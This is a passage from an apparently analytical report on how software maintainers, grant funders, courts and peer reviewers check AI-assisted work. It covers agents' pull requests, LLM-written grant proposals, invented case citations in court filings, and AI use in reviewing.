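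Maintainers rarely seem to have asked for the evidence that would have helped, as only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes include a request for a measurement. Projects merged 55% of the fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that did not, which is no detectable difference. A project's past decisions predicted acceptance much better. Projects that had merged the smallest share of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged the largest share accepted 84%. Some of this gap is due to trust that an agent has earned by sending good changes, and some is due to operators who always merge their own agent's work.

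## Can grant panels tell a strong proposal from a well-written one?

A grant panel judges work that hasn't started, so it has no results to test and relies on the argument, the presentation and the applicant's record. By contrast, a software maintainer who doubts that a change makes a program faster can time the program.

In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), Australian statistician Adrian Barnett describes how easy it has become to produce a proposal's argument and presentation. He gave an OpenAI writing tool the criteria for a medical research grant, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of one of his own failed proposals. Two hours and about twenty prompts later, he had a nearly finished application with relevant, accurate citations. He thought it flowed better than his original, which got bogged down in "what ifs", and could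 win funding with some polishing, but no panel scored it. The original may also have been more useful to reviewers, who need to know where a plan might fail.

Reviewers often disagree about proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) analysed 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.24 between two reviewers' scores and 0.38 between two panel members' scores. If reviewers differ only by random error, the average score of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of another three. Even close agreement would not prove the reviewers right, because reviewers who all like a confident style will agree with each other.

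Applicants also began using more promotional language long before chatbots. Peng (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, cites a count of promotional words in proposals funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Their frequency rose from about 6,000 per million words in 1985 to 13,000 in 2020.

### More applications, and fewer bad ones

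In April 2026 Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), published an analysis in *Nature* of applications to 12 funders in six countries and the European Union. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, which implies growth of about 34% in 2025 alone. The three-year increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The share of applications below the quality threshold for further consideration fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

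Rees and Wilsdon expect AI agents to push both trends further, because an agent can study a researcher's publications and past successful proposals, then write an application with little supervision. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls the result "quality compression", in which the worst proposals improve but the best don't, making it harder to tell an excellent idea from an adequate one. Panels would have to choose largely arbitrarily among many good-looking proposals.

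Part of the problem is a shortage of money. If a funder with 100 awards gets 1,570 applications instead of 1,000, its success rate falls from 10% to 6.4%, and it must turn down more good projects even if its panels rank every application perfectly. Uniform polish makes selection worse only if panels used to learn something about the research from differences in polish. Galdin and Silbert showed that tailored writing was informative in applications for freelance coding jobs, but nobody seems to have measured this for grants. Some of the old differences came from fluent English or a university's professional grant writers, and panels lose nothing useful when those differences disappear. Rees also assumes that AI won't improve the best proposals, though AI may well help with research plans as well as wording.

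The figures can't show how much of the growth AI caused. Rees and Wilsdon wrote that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint" whether or how AI use was linked to the changes, although Wilsdon thinks AI likely explains a significant part of the increase. The quality comparison starts four years before ChatGPT, so other causes could also have affected the results.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Its call for 2027 Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the previous call. The projected success rate fell from 8.8% to about 4.8%, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026). But the ERC had also opened the call to anyone up to ten years past a PhD, whereas applicants previously had to be two to seven years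 past it. Budget cuts also reduced the number of grants from 421 to 373, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). With 421 grants the rate would still have dropped to about 5.5%, so most of the fall came from the extra applications.

Wider eligibility also doesn't fully explain the increase. Starting Grant applications had already risen by 22% and 13% in the two previous calls. Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

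### What LLM help is associated with

Funders usually keep proposals confidential, so researchers rarely see the ones that fail. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 5,700 proposals that two large US universities had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025. They also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards. Their paper, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, appeared as a preprint in January and in *PNAS* in August.

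They estimated LLM use from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 reduce abstracts from 2021 to bullet points and expand them back into prose, then compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten sentences. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 12% of LLM ones. If it appears in 4% of sentences in a later batch, the best estimate is that an LLM modified 20% of them, because 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The method uses many words and finds the share of LLM-modified sentences that best fits all their frequencies.

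The estimated share of LLM-assisted text in the abstracts rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15%. Estimates for single abstracts are rough because an abstract has few sentences. They also miss applicants who used an LLM to plan a study but wrote the abstract themselves.

Qian and colleagues measured an abstract's originality by its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, using software that places abstracts on similar subjects close together. Awards with high LLM use (the 75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower on this measure at the NSF than those with low use (the 25th percentile), and about four points lower at the NIH. They compared grants by the same investigator, so the difference does not merely reflect conventional researchers using LLMs more.

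The data don't fully support the Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), because an LLM may have put an unusual idea into more standard words without changing it. Comparing the 2021 abstracts with LLM rewrites of them would show how much of the drop comes from wording alone, but the preprint doesn't report that test.

When Qian and colleagues compared NIH proposals from the same investigator, moving from low to high LLM use was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. When they compared proposals across investigators, adjusting for year, field and the amount requested, the association was about a third as large and could easily have been due to chance. Resubmission might explain part of the difference. Someone who revises and resubmits a rejected proposal probably has a better chance the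 second time, and during these years was probably also using an LLM more by then.

They found no significant association at the NSF and concluded that the effect depends on the agency. But the NSF sample was small, and the two agencies may not differ at all. At the NSF, the estimated probability of funding was 0.02 higher for an abstract written entirely by an LLM than for one with no LLM text, with a margin of error of 0.18. At the NIH, it was 0.19 higher.

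NIH awards with high LLM use led to about 5% more papers than those with low use, with no clear increase in highly cited ones. NSF awards showed no detectable difference in either. Weaker projects that won NIH grants through polish might be expected to produce fewer papers, but the same researchers may have used LLMs to write up their results faster, and paper counts don't show whether the papers are correct. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian says the team can only speculate about why NIH reviewers favoured these proposals. He suggests that reviewers may reward incremental projects that will reliably produce papers, and that LLM drafts may fit that template.

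None of these results measures factual error. How closely a proposal resembles last year's awards doesn't show whether it is accurate or whether its preliminary results can be reproduced. There is little direct evidence about false claims in funded proposals. The NIH's 2025 policy on AI lists fabricated citations among the risks but gives no counts, and no funder seems to have published an audit of the references or preliminary data in the proposals it funded. Funders have the full text and could repeat what GPTZero did with NeurIPS papers, but outsiders can't easily do so because usually only the abstract of a funded proposal becomes public.

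### Limits on applicants

NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, the agency has accepted at most six a year from each investigator, apart from training and conference grants. It also refuses to consider applications with any section "substantially developed by AI". If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation or terminate the grant. NIH still allows applicants limited use of AI to reduce administrative work (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025).

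The AI rule concerns who wrote the text, not whether it is accurate. The policy does not define "substantially". Rees considers such bans unenforceable because detectors produce so many false positives, and Barnett objects that disqualifying people for AI text is unfair to non-native speakers who use AI to improve their English.

The cap was unlikely to reduce the total number of applications much, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. A year after it took effect, the NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, up from the previous record of 33,640, with small-business applications still to come. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) gives these figures without explaining the rise. Most panels now discuss 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half, a change the NIH first made to clear a backlog after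 a lapse in government funding. Three reviewers still write critiques of every application, but those in the middle third can now win funding without the panel discussing them.

ERC panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now get more than 250. To limit resubmissions, the ERC (2026) announced on 16 April 2026 that unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer than before to reapply. Researchers objected, and on 29 April the ERC (2026) restored the old rules for Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants but kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups. Under the restored rules, people who got a C in the first stage of the 2025 or 2026 call, or a B in 2026, cannot apply in 2027.

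A waiting period reduces the number of applications and penalizes people who submit poor ones. The penalty raises L in the earlier inequality and gives applicants a reason to check their work first. But if ERC reviewers agree as weakly as those in Yusuf's sample, the waiting period also penalizes some people with good proposals and bad luck. It is probably worst for those whose contract or eligibility is about to run out.

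### Alternatives to the written proposal

| Alternative | What it can test | Whom it is likely to disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Whether the applicant has completed sound work before | Newcomers and people in neglected fields |
| Interview | Whether applicants understand their own plan | People who are nervous or less fluent in the panel's language |
| Short outline | Very little beyond the appeal of the idea | People whose case depends on technical detail |
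| Partial lottery | Nothing beyond the review that selects the pool | Applicants whom a good panel would have ranked first |
| Funding in stages | Whether the first part of the work succeeded | Teams that can't keep their staff between stages |

Rees and Wilsdon favour giving more weight to researchers, their teams and their previous work. They also suggest using AI to compare an applicant's record with the statements in the application. This would be a real check on those statements, but the record may be less reliable than it looks because reviewers miss many errors in the papers that make it up. The Australian Academy of Science also warns that AI could make publication metrics less reliable.

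Past success also depends partly on past funding. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Thijs Bol and colleagues of early-career researchers in the Netherlands. The study compared applicants just above and just below a funding threshold, whose review scores were nearly identical. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that research made possible by the first grant explained the gap. A panel that relies on track record may therefore be rewarding applicants for an earlier funding decision that was close to chance.

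Interviews are harder to delegate to an AI agent. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, is including them among the measures it adopts from October 2026, as a form of in-person verification for higher-risk awards. An applicant who doesn't understand an AI-written plan would probably struggle with the questions, but one who sincerely believes in a flawed plan might do very well. Interviews also take so long that funders usually hold them only for shortlisted applicants. The ERC does this, so the written proposal still decides who gets an interview.

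Short outlines save everyone time but leave out details where a reviewer might find a mistake. ERC proposals already separate five pages on the idea from seven on methods and implementation, according to ICTP's *ERC publishes Work Programme 2027*. Asking for only the first five would make applying even easier, which might attract more applications. UKRI is instead making more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications, but each reviewer still has nothing more decisive to check.

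In a partial lottery, reviewers shortlist the proposals they rate highest, and the funder draws the winners from the shortlist at random. Panels don't have to rank proposals they can't reliably tell apart, and a shortlisted newcomer has the same chance as a famous professor. But a polished, weak proposal that makes the shortlist also has the same chance as a strong one. Unless the funder limits applications, a lottery also rewards people for submitting as many passable proposals as they can.

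Barnett would shift reviewers' effort from proposals to finished work. A group that completed a good experiment on time and within budget would submit its publications and a report, and a favourable review would earn it money for future projects. Reviewers would judge whether the group did the work competently, whatever the result. They could examine data and methods instead of promises. Barnett concedes that the scheme would not suit early-career researchers or risky projects.

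Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, judged by how much uncertainty they resolve, for questions that aren't yet ready for a full application. Their example is a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a language that has few speakers and no established dataset. A preparation grant could pay to build one, and reviewers could then examine the dataset before deciding whether to fund the study.

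## How do invented cases in court filings come to light?

Anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, unlike whether a research plan will succeed. A US citation such as 925 F.3d 1339 gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page where the decision starts, so a reader can check whether the named case is there. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), an article from the non-profit that runs the free website CourtListener, says the site has a lookup tool that takes the user from a citation to the case. Courts therefore have an easier decisive check than journals, software projects or funders, but somebody still has to carry it out.

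### Who looks up the cases

A court clerk accepts a filing without checking the law it cites, so a brief full of invented cases enters the record as easily as any other. In US federal courts, the clerk may not refuse a document just because its format is wrong.

The opposing side has a good reason to look up each cited case, since it needs to explain why the case doesn't apply. Courts have begun to make the side that cited invented cases pay for this work. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois law firm and partner who had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered the fake citations in their filing.

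Opposing lawyers don't always catch invented material. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a brief were invented. The other side had not pointed this out, which was one reason the judges refused to award it any costs.

Judges and their law clerks usually read the cases that matter to a decision. They have less reason to look up a case cited to support an argument they are going to reject, so invented cases probably go unnoticed more often in losing briefs.

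A failed search for a cited case is weaker evidence than a successful one, because no free collection is complete and many decisions never appear in a published series. Even CourtListener, which holds more than 18 million citations, is incomplete. Finding a different case on the cited page is much more conclusive than finding nothing.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known example was a suit by Roberto Mata, who said a serving cart injured his knee on an Avianca flight. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) is the judge's own account of the case.

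In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because a two-year time limit had passed. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find cases to support a response. Schwartz wasn't admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response. LoDuca read it for flow and large grammatical errors but did not look at any of the cases.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
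|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files the answer |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they can't find most of the cases, and list seven |
| 11 and 12 April | Castel, whose own search has also failed, orders LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions |
| 25 April | LoDuca files excerpts from eight and says he can't find the ninth |
| 25 May | Facing possible sanctions, the lawyers begin to admit what happened |
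| 22 June | Castel fines the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly |

The opponent checked the citations in two weeks, but another three months passed because the lawyers would not admit that the cases were fake. Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had searched for Varghese v. China Southern Airlines and failed to find it, but assumed that ChatGPT had found it somewhere he couldn't. Judge Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. He ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as an author of a fake decision. The legal news site Above the Law reported that he also dismissed Mata's suit.

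The order to supply copies did not settle whether the cases were real, because ChatGPT had also written the excerpts, so Castel had to check other sources. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that it had not, and both the docket number and the page in the law reports belonged to other cases. The text was also gibberish. It began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turned into a claim by Anish Varghese, who had been refused a seat on a flight.

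Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. Honest filers would then discover before filing that a case is missing. The court would still have to compare the copy with an independent record.

### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of such decisions. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries record only a warning, so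 the total is not a count of sanctions.

The database must undercount filings with invented material, because it leaves out those in which nobody noticed the problem, the judge ignored it, or the parties settled first. It also depends on public access to court records, so its coverage is best in the United States. Sometimes even the court doesn't find out whether a filing contains invented material. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the judge warned a self-represented man without settling that question, but Charlotin's software found at least two hallucinations in his brief.

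Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written arguments, so his count can't be turned into a rate.

Most of the entries involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The pattern is similar in the UK, where the barrister Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases.

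These figures don't show that people without lawyers are more careless, because we don't know how many filings each group makes with AI. Mistakes by people without lawyers may also be easier to catch, because they often face an opponent whose lawyer will look up the cases. If neither side has a lawyer, only the court is likely to look them up.

The same caution applies to comparisons between firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half of the firms were lawyers working alone. Small firms may have less help with checking, but they also make up much of the profession. Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of these cases with their share of all filings.

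### When the court makes the mistake

An invented case does more harm when a judge adopts it. In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. Judges in many US courts ask the winning side to draft orders, which saves time but leaves the wording to someone with an interest in the result. The judge seems to have signed this one without looking up the cases.

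The wife pointed out the invented cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer responded with eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the matter back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The order would probably have stood if she had not appealed.

Two US federal judges withdrew or replaced orders in July 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities suit contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who weren't parties to the suit and quoted words that weren't in the law. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's order. Both said the drafts had gone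 out before the usual review.

Both suits had active opponents, who noticed the errors soon after the orders appeared. But the parties don't see a judge's draft before it takes effect, so only the judge's own staff could have caught the errors in time. It is also more awkward for the losing side to tell a judge that the ruling contains invented material than to say so about an opponent's brief.

Arbitration may be more exposed to invented cases, because the parties can usually challenge an award only on narrow grounds. Charlotin lists a November 2025 award, in Osman Medical Centre v. Santé Québec, for an invented case. An application to set the award aside is still pending.

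### Real cases that don't say what the brief claims

When a cited case is real, looking up the citation does not reveal that a brief misquotes or misstates it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) lists 16 invented quotations in a lawyer's brief, most of them attributed to real decisions, and five other serious misstatements. For example, the brief said that an earlier court had reversed a penalty when that court had upheld it.

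The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges went through the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the problem passages. They concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief, had not checked it, and had misled them about it. They fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been frank.

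In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal, the Sixth Circuit's judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw, a leading legal database. The judges then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also said that an earlier decision, *United States v. Washington*, had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's role in a crime, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer had practised for 40 years and spent six hours working on the AI draft, but evidently didn't open the cases it cited.

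An invented quotation is almost as easy to expose as an invented case, since a reader can open the decision and search for the words. A false paraphrase takes longer because somebody has to read the decision closely. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a citation with this kind of error passes a database check, and that a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. Even after a close reading, lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a case stands for, and they were overstating what cases support long before they had AI.

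Correcting the quotation can therefore make the error harder to find. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants reported invented quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyers who filed it admitted the next day that they had used AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. But according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the defendants then noticed that the lawyers had only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

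Specialised research tools, which search a legal database before they answer, reduce the risk without removing it. Varun Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so most of the errors may not have been invented cases. They tested the tools in 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. Charlotin compared the tools' marketing over the years and found that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

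Hicks describes more recent research by Harvey, a legal AI company, that found other weaknesses. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a decision, can catch the last of these errors, but only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to catch the other two.

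### What courts require of lawyers

The judges in Fletcher and Farris said that lawyers must verify what they submit, whether or not they use AI. The Fletcher judges added that nobody can still plead ignorance of the risk. The Farris judges held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer and that a lawyer can't leave the checking to unqualified staff. They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it, and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

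Kegler Brown, a law firm, compares Farris with Dec v. Mullin, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier, and finds that the two courts agreed about the duty but not about how harshly to penalize a lawyer who neglects it.

In Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey (2025), England's High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It warned that guidance alone was not enough and that penalties could go as far as contempt of court. The following year, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case in the same court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search. A rule that covers only deliberate AI use could miss people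 who now come across AI-written statements of law without choosing to use a chatbot.

The Fifth Circuit, which decided Fletcher, proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court dropped the proposal after receiving 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accuracy. According to UNC Law Library, Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

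Florida's wording usefully covers citations however the filer produced them. It may also help people without lawyers, who might not otherwise know they need to look up each case. But a signature doesn't guarantee that the filer checked the citations. LoDuca signed the filing in Mata under penalty of perjury, just below a statement that its contents were true.

### Why the filings continue

Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, long after the lawyers in Mata had become notorious. More use of AI, little fear of the consequences and better detection could each explain this. The trouble is that the number of decisions in a given period depends on all of them together:

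N = U × e × d × w.

Here U is the number of filings with unchecked AI text, e is the share of those that contain an invented or misdescribed authority, d is the share of these faulty filings that somebody detects, and w is the share of detected ones that lead to a decision Charlotin can find. With made-up values of U = 20,000, e = 10%, d = 50% and w = 40%, N is 400. Doubling either U or w gives 800, so the database, which records only N, can't be used to tell which of them changed.

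eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This isn't convincing. Lawyers who have learned to look for invented cases will look in the briefs they are answering now. They have little reason to go back to old suits, and a judge will rarely write a new decision about one.

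The quarterly number of cases has since fallen. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, which would lower e. That is plausible, and wider use of AI alone can't explain a fall.

Some of the fall may not be real. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 decisions from before 2026. In late January 2026 the Charlotin page had 912 entries, at least 50 of them from that month, so he must have added at least 80 of the older decisions later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped writing about an increasingly familiar problem, and Charlotin may be recording fewer of the decisions they do write, since he told Bloomberg Law that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".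 Either change would lower w even if briefs had not improved.

The database has more information about what happens to people who are caught. These are the outcomes in 50 entries from January 2026, leaving out the only one that involved a prosecutor.

| Recorded outcome | People representing themselves | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, alone or with another order | 16 | 5 |
| Fine or order to pay costs | 3 | 2 |
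| Referral to a professional body | 0 | 2 |
| Order to explain the filing | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 6 |
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 21 |

The entries were only days or weeks old, so some of these people may have received a penalty later, but few had to pay anything at that stage. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports the same leniency in New York. Judges have reason to be lenient with people who can't afford a lawyer, but someone who expects only a warning has less reason to check that the cases exist.

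That doesn't prove that low perceived risk is the cause. A penalty deters only if it is large enough given the chance of being caught and the submitter believes there may be an error to find. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". A lawyer who thinks that way sees no need to check, however large the fine. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. But ignorance is a less likely explanation for anyone who had already been caught, and five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

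To separate these causes, researchers would need a random sample of filings, including unchallenged ones. They could run the citations through CourtListener's bulk lookup service, check by hand any it doesn't find, and repeat this every few months to learn how common invented cases are and whether the number is falling. By following the same filings through the courts, they could also measure what share of the invented cases an opponent or judge catches, which can't be calculated from a list of only those that were caught.

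## Do AI reviewers make the check stricter or weaker?

Software can look up thousands of citations, and reviewers, conferences and funders now use AI for much more than that. Whether this makes the check stricter depends on the task. A reviewer can delegate their judgement to an LLM, a funder or conference can ask an LLM for a score, and anyone can use one to search for specific errors. The evidence is best for error searches, where current models find many faults that people miss. They also raise points that are wrong or trivial, and few studies have counted those.

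### Reviewers who delegate

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined the public reviews of about 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs for spelling and grammar, but a review written entirely by an LLM could breach its code of ethics.

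Pangram benefits from findings like this, but false alarms on human writing probably don't explain the result. In the company's own test, its detector labelled no ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT as fully AI-generated. That test didn't measure how well the detector separates reviews written by an LLM from human reviews polished by one. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which five detectors often labelled polished human reviews as LLM-written, so the true share of LLM-written reviews may be lower than 21%.

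Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average of 4.4 points, compared with about 4.1 for human-written ones. Emi takes the gap as a sign that reviewers let AI choose the score as well as write the text, since using AI only to polish the wording should leave the score unchanged. That is plausible, but the two groups of reviews covered different papers and came from different people, and reviewers who delegate to AI may be more lenient anyway.

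The experiment at ICML 2026 avoided this problem by assigning policies at random. The conservative policy barred reviewers from using an LLM at any stage. The permissive policy let them use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the conservative one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers, which scored an average of 3.31 out of 6, and 26.5% of the others, which averaged 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer.

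Many reviewers ignored the rules, though. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it forbade. The experiment therefore measured the effect of assigning reviewers a policy, which can be much smaller than the effect of LLM use itself.

In a second part of the experiment, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to either a ban on LLMs or a permissive policy, then compared the two groups' scores for the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07. In a sample of these reviews, Pangram's detector classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed the writing of only about 13 reviews in 100. If writing with an LLM raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, the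 gap between the policies would be about 0.04 points (0.13 × 0.3), too small for the experiment to detect. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy. With that difference in use, the same effect would produce a gap of about 0.2 points, which the experiment would have detected. But the survey counts any use, including help with reading, and people who broke the rules may not have said so.

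Even perfect compliance would not have settled the question of delegation, because neither policy allowed reviewers to delegate. Scores also don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Two reviewers may both give a paper a 3, one because the result seems minor and the other because a proof is wrong, but only the second gives the editor a reason to check the proof. Area chairs rated the permissive-policy reviews slightly higher in one of the two comparisons, but Kim and colleagues caution that LLM text may look better without being more accurate.

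### Asking for a score

A quick score is useful to funders with too many applications. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a scheme at the Spanish foundation la Caixa, which rejects a proposal without full review only if an LLM and two human reviewers all rate it as weak. This limits the damage from a bad score, because the LLM can't reject a proposal by itself and experts still have to read any polished proposal it overrates. A funder that used the same scores to choose winners would not have these protections.

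The same work compared scores from medium-sized LLMs with experts' scores for old Swedish medical proposals and found only weak correlations. The closest match came when the models were given only the title and summary, so the scores that agreed best with the experts involved no check of the research plan.

Weak agreement between LLM and expert scores is hard to interpret. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues found low correlations between the two for UK applications, but the correlation between two expert reviewers was also only 0.24. If each reviewer's score combines the proposal's real quality with random error, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with a single reviewer's at only √0.24, or about 0.49. An LLM that disagrees with an expert may therefore still be right, and agreement may only reflect a shared taste in prose.

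A more direct test is to damage a proposal and check whether the LLM detects it. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) does this with six UK proposals, too few to estimate how often LLMs would catch such damage for funders in general. Automated scoring can reward presentation over substance. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) warns against relying on such tools.

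### Hunting for errors in papers

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, found 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that some might be unreported.

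These catch rates are mostly higher than the roughly one third of errors that human reviewers caught in the *BMJ* studies, but the papers and errors were different, and Litvak did not test people on his set. Omissions are hard for people to catch too. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. The other comments may include real faults in the original papers, quibbles and mistakes, but nobody has sorted them. Pooling makes this worse, because the 11 configurations Litvak lists made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. An editor would need a lot of time to find the ones that matter.

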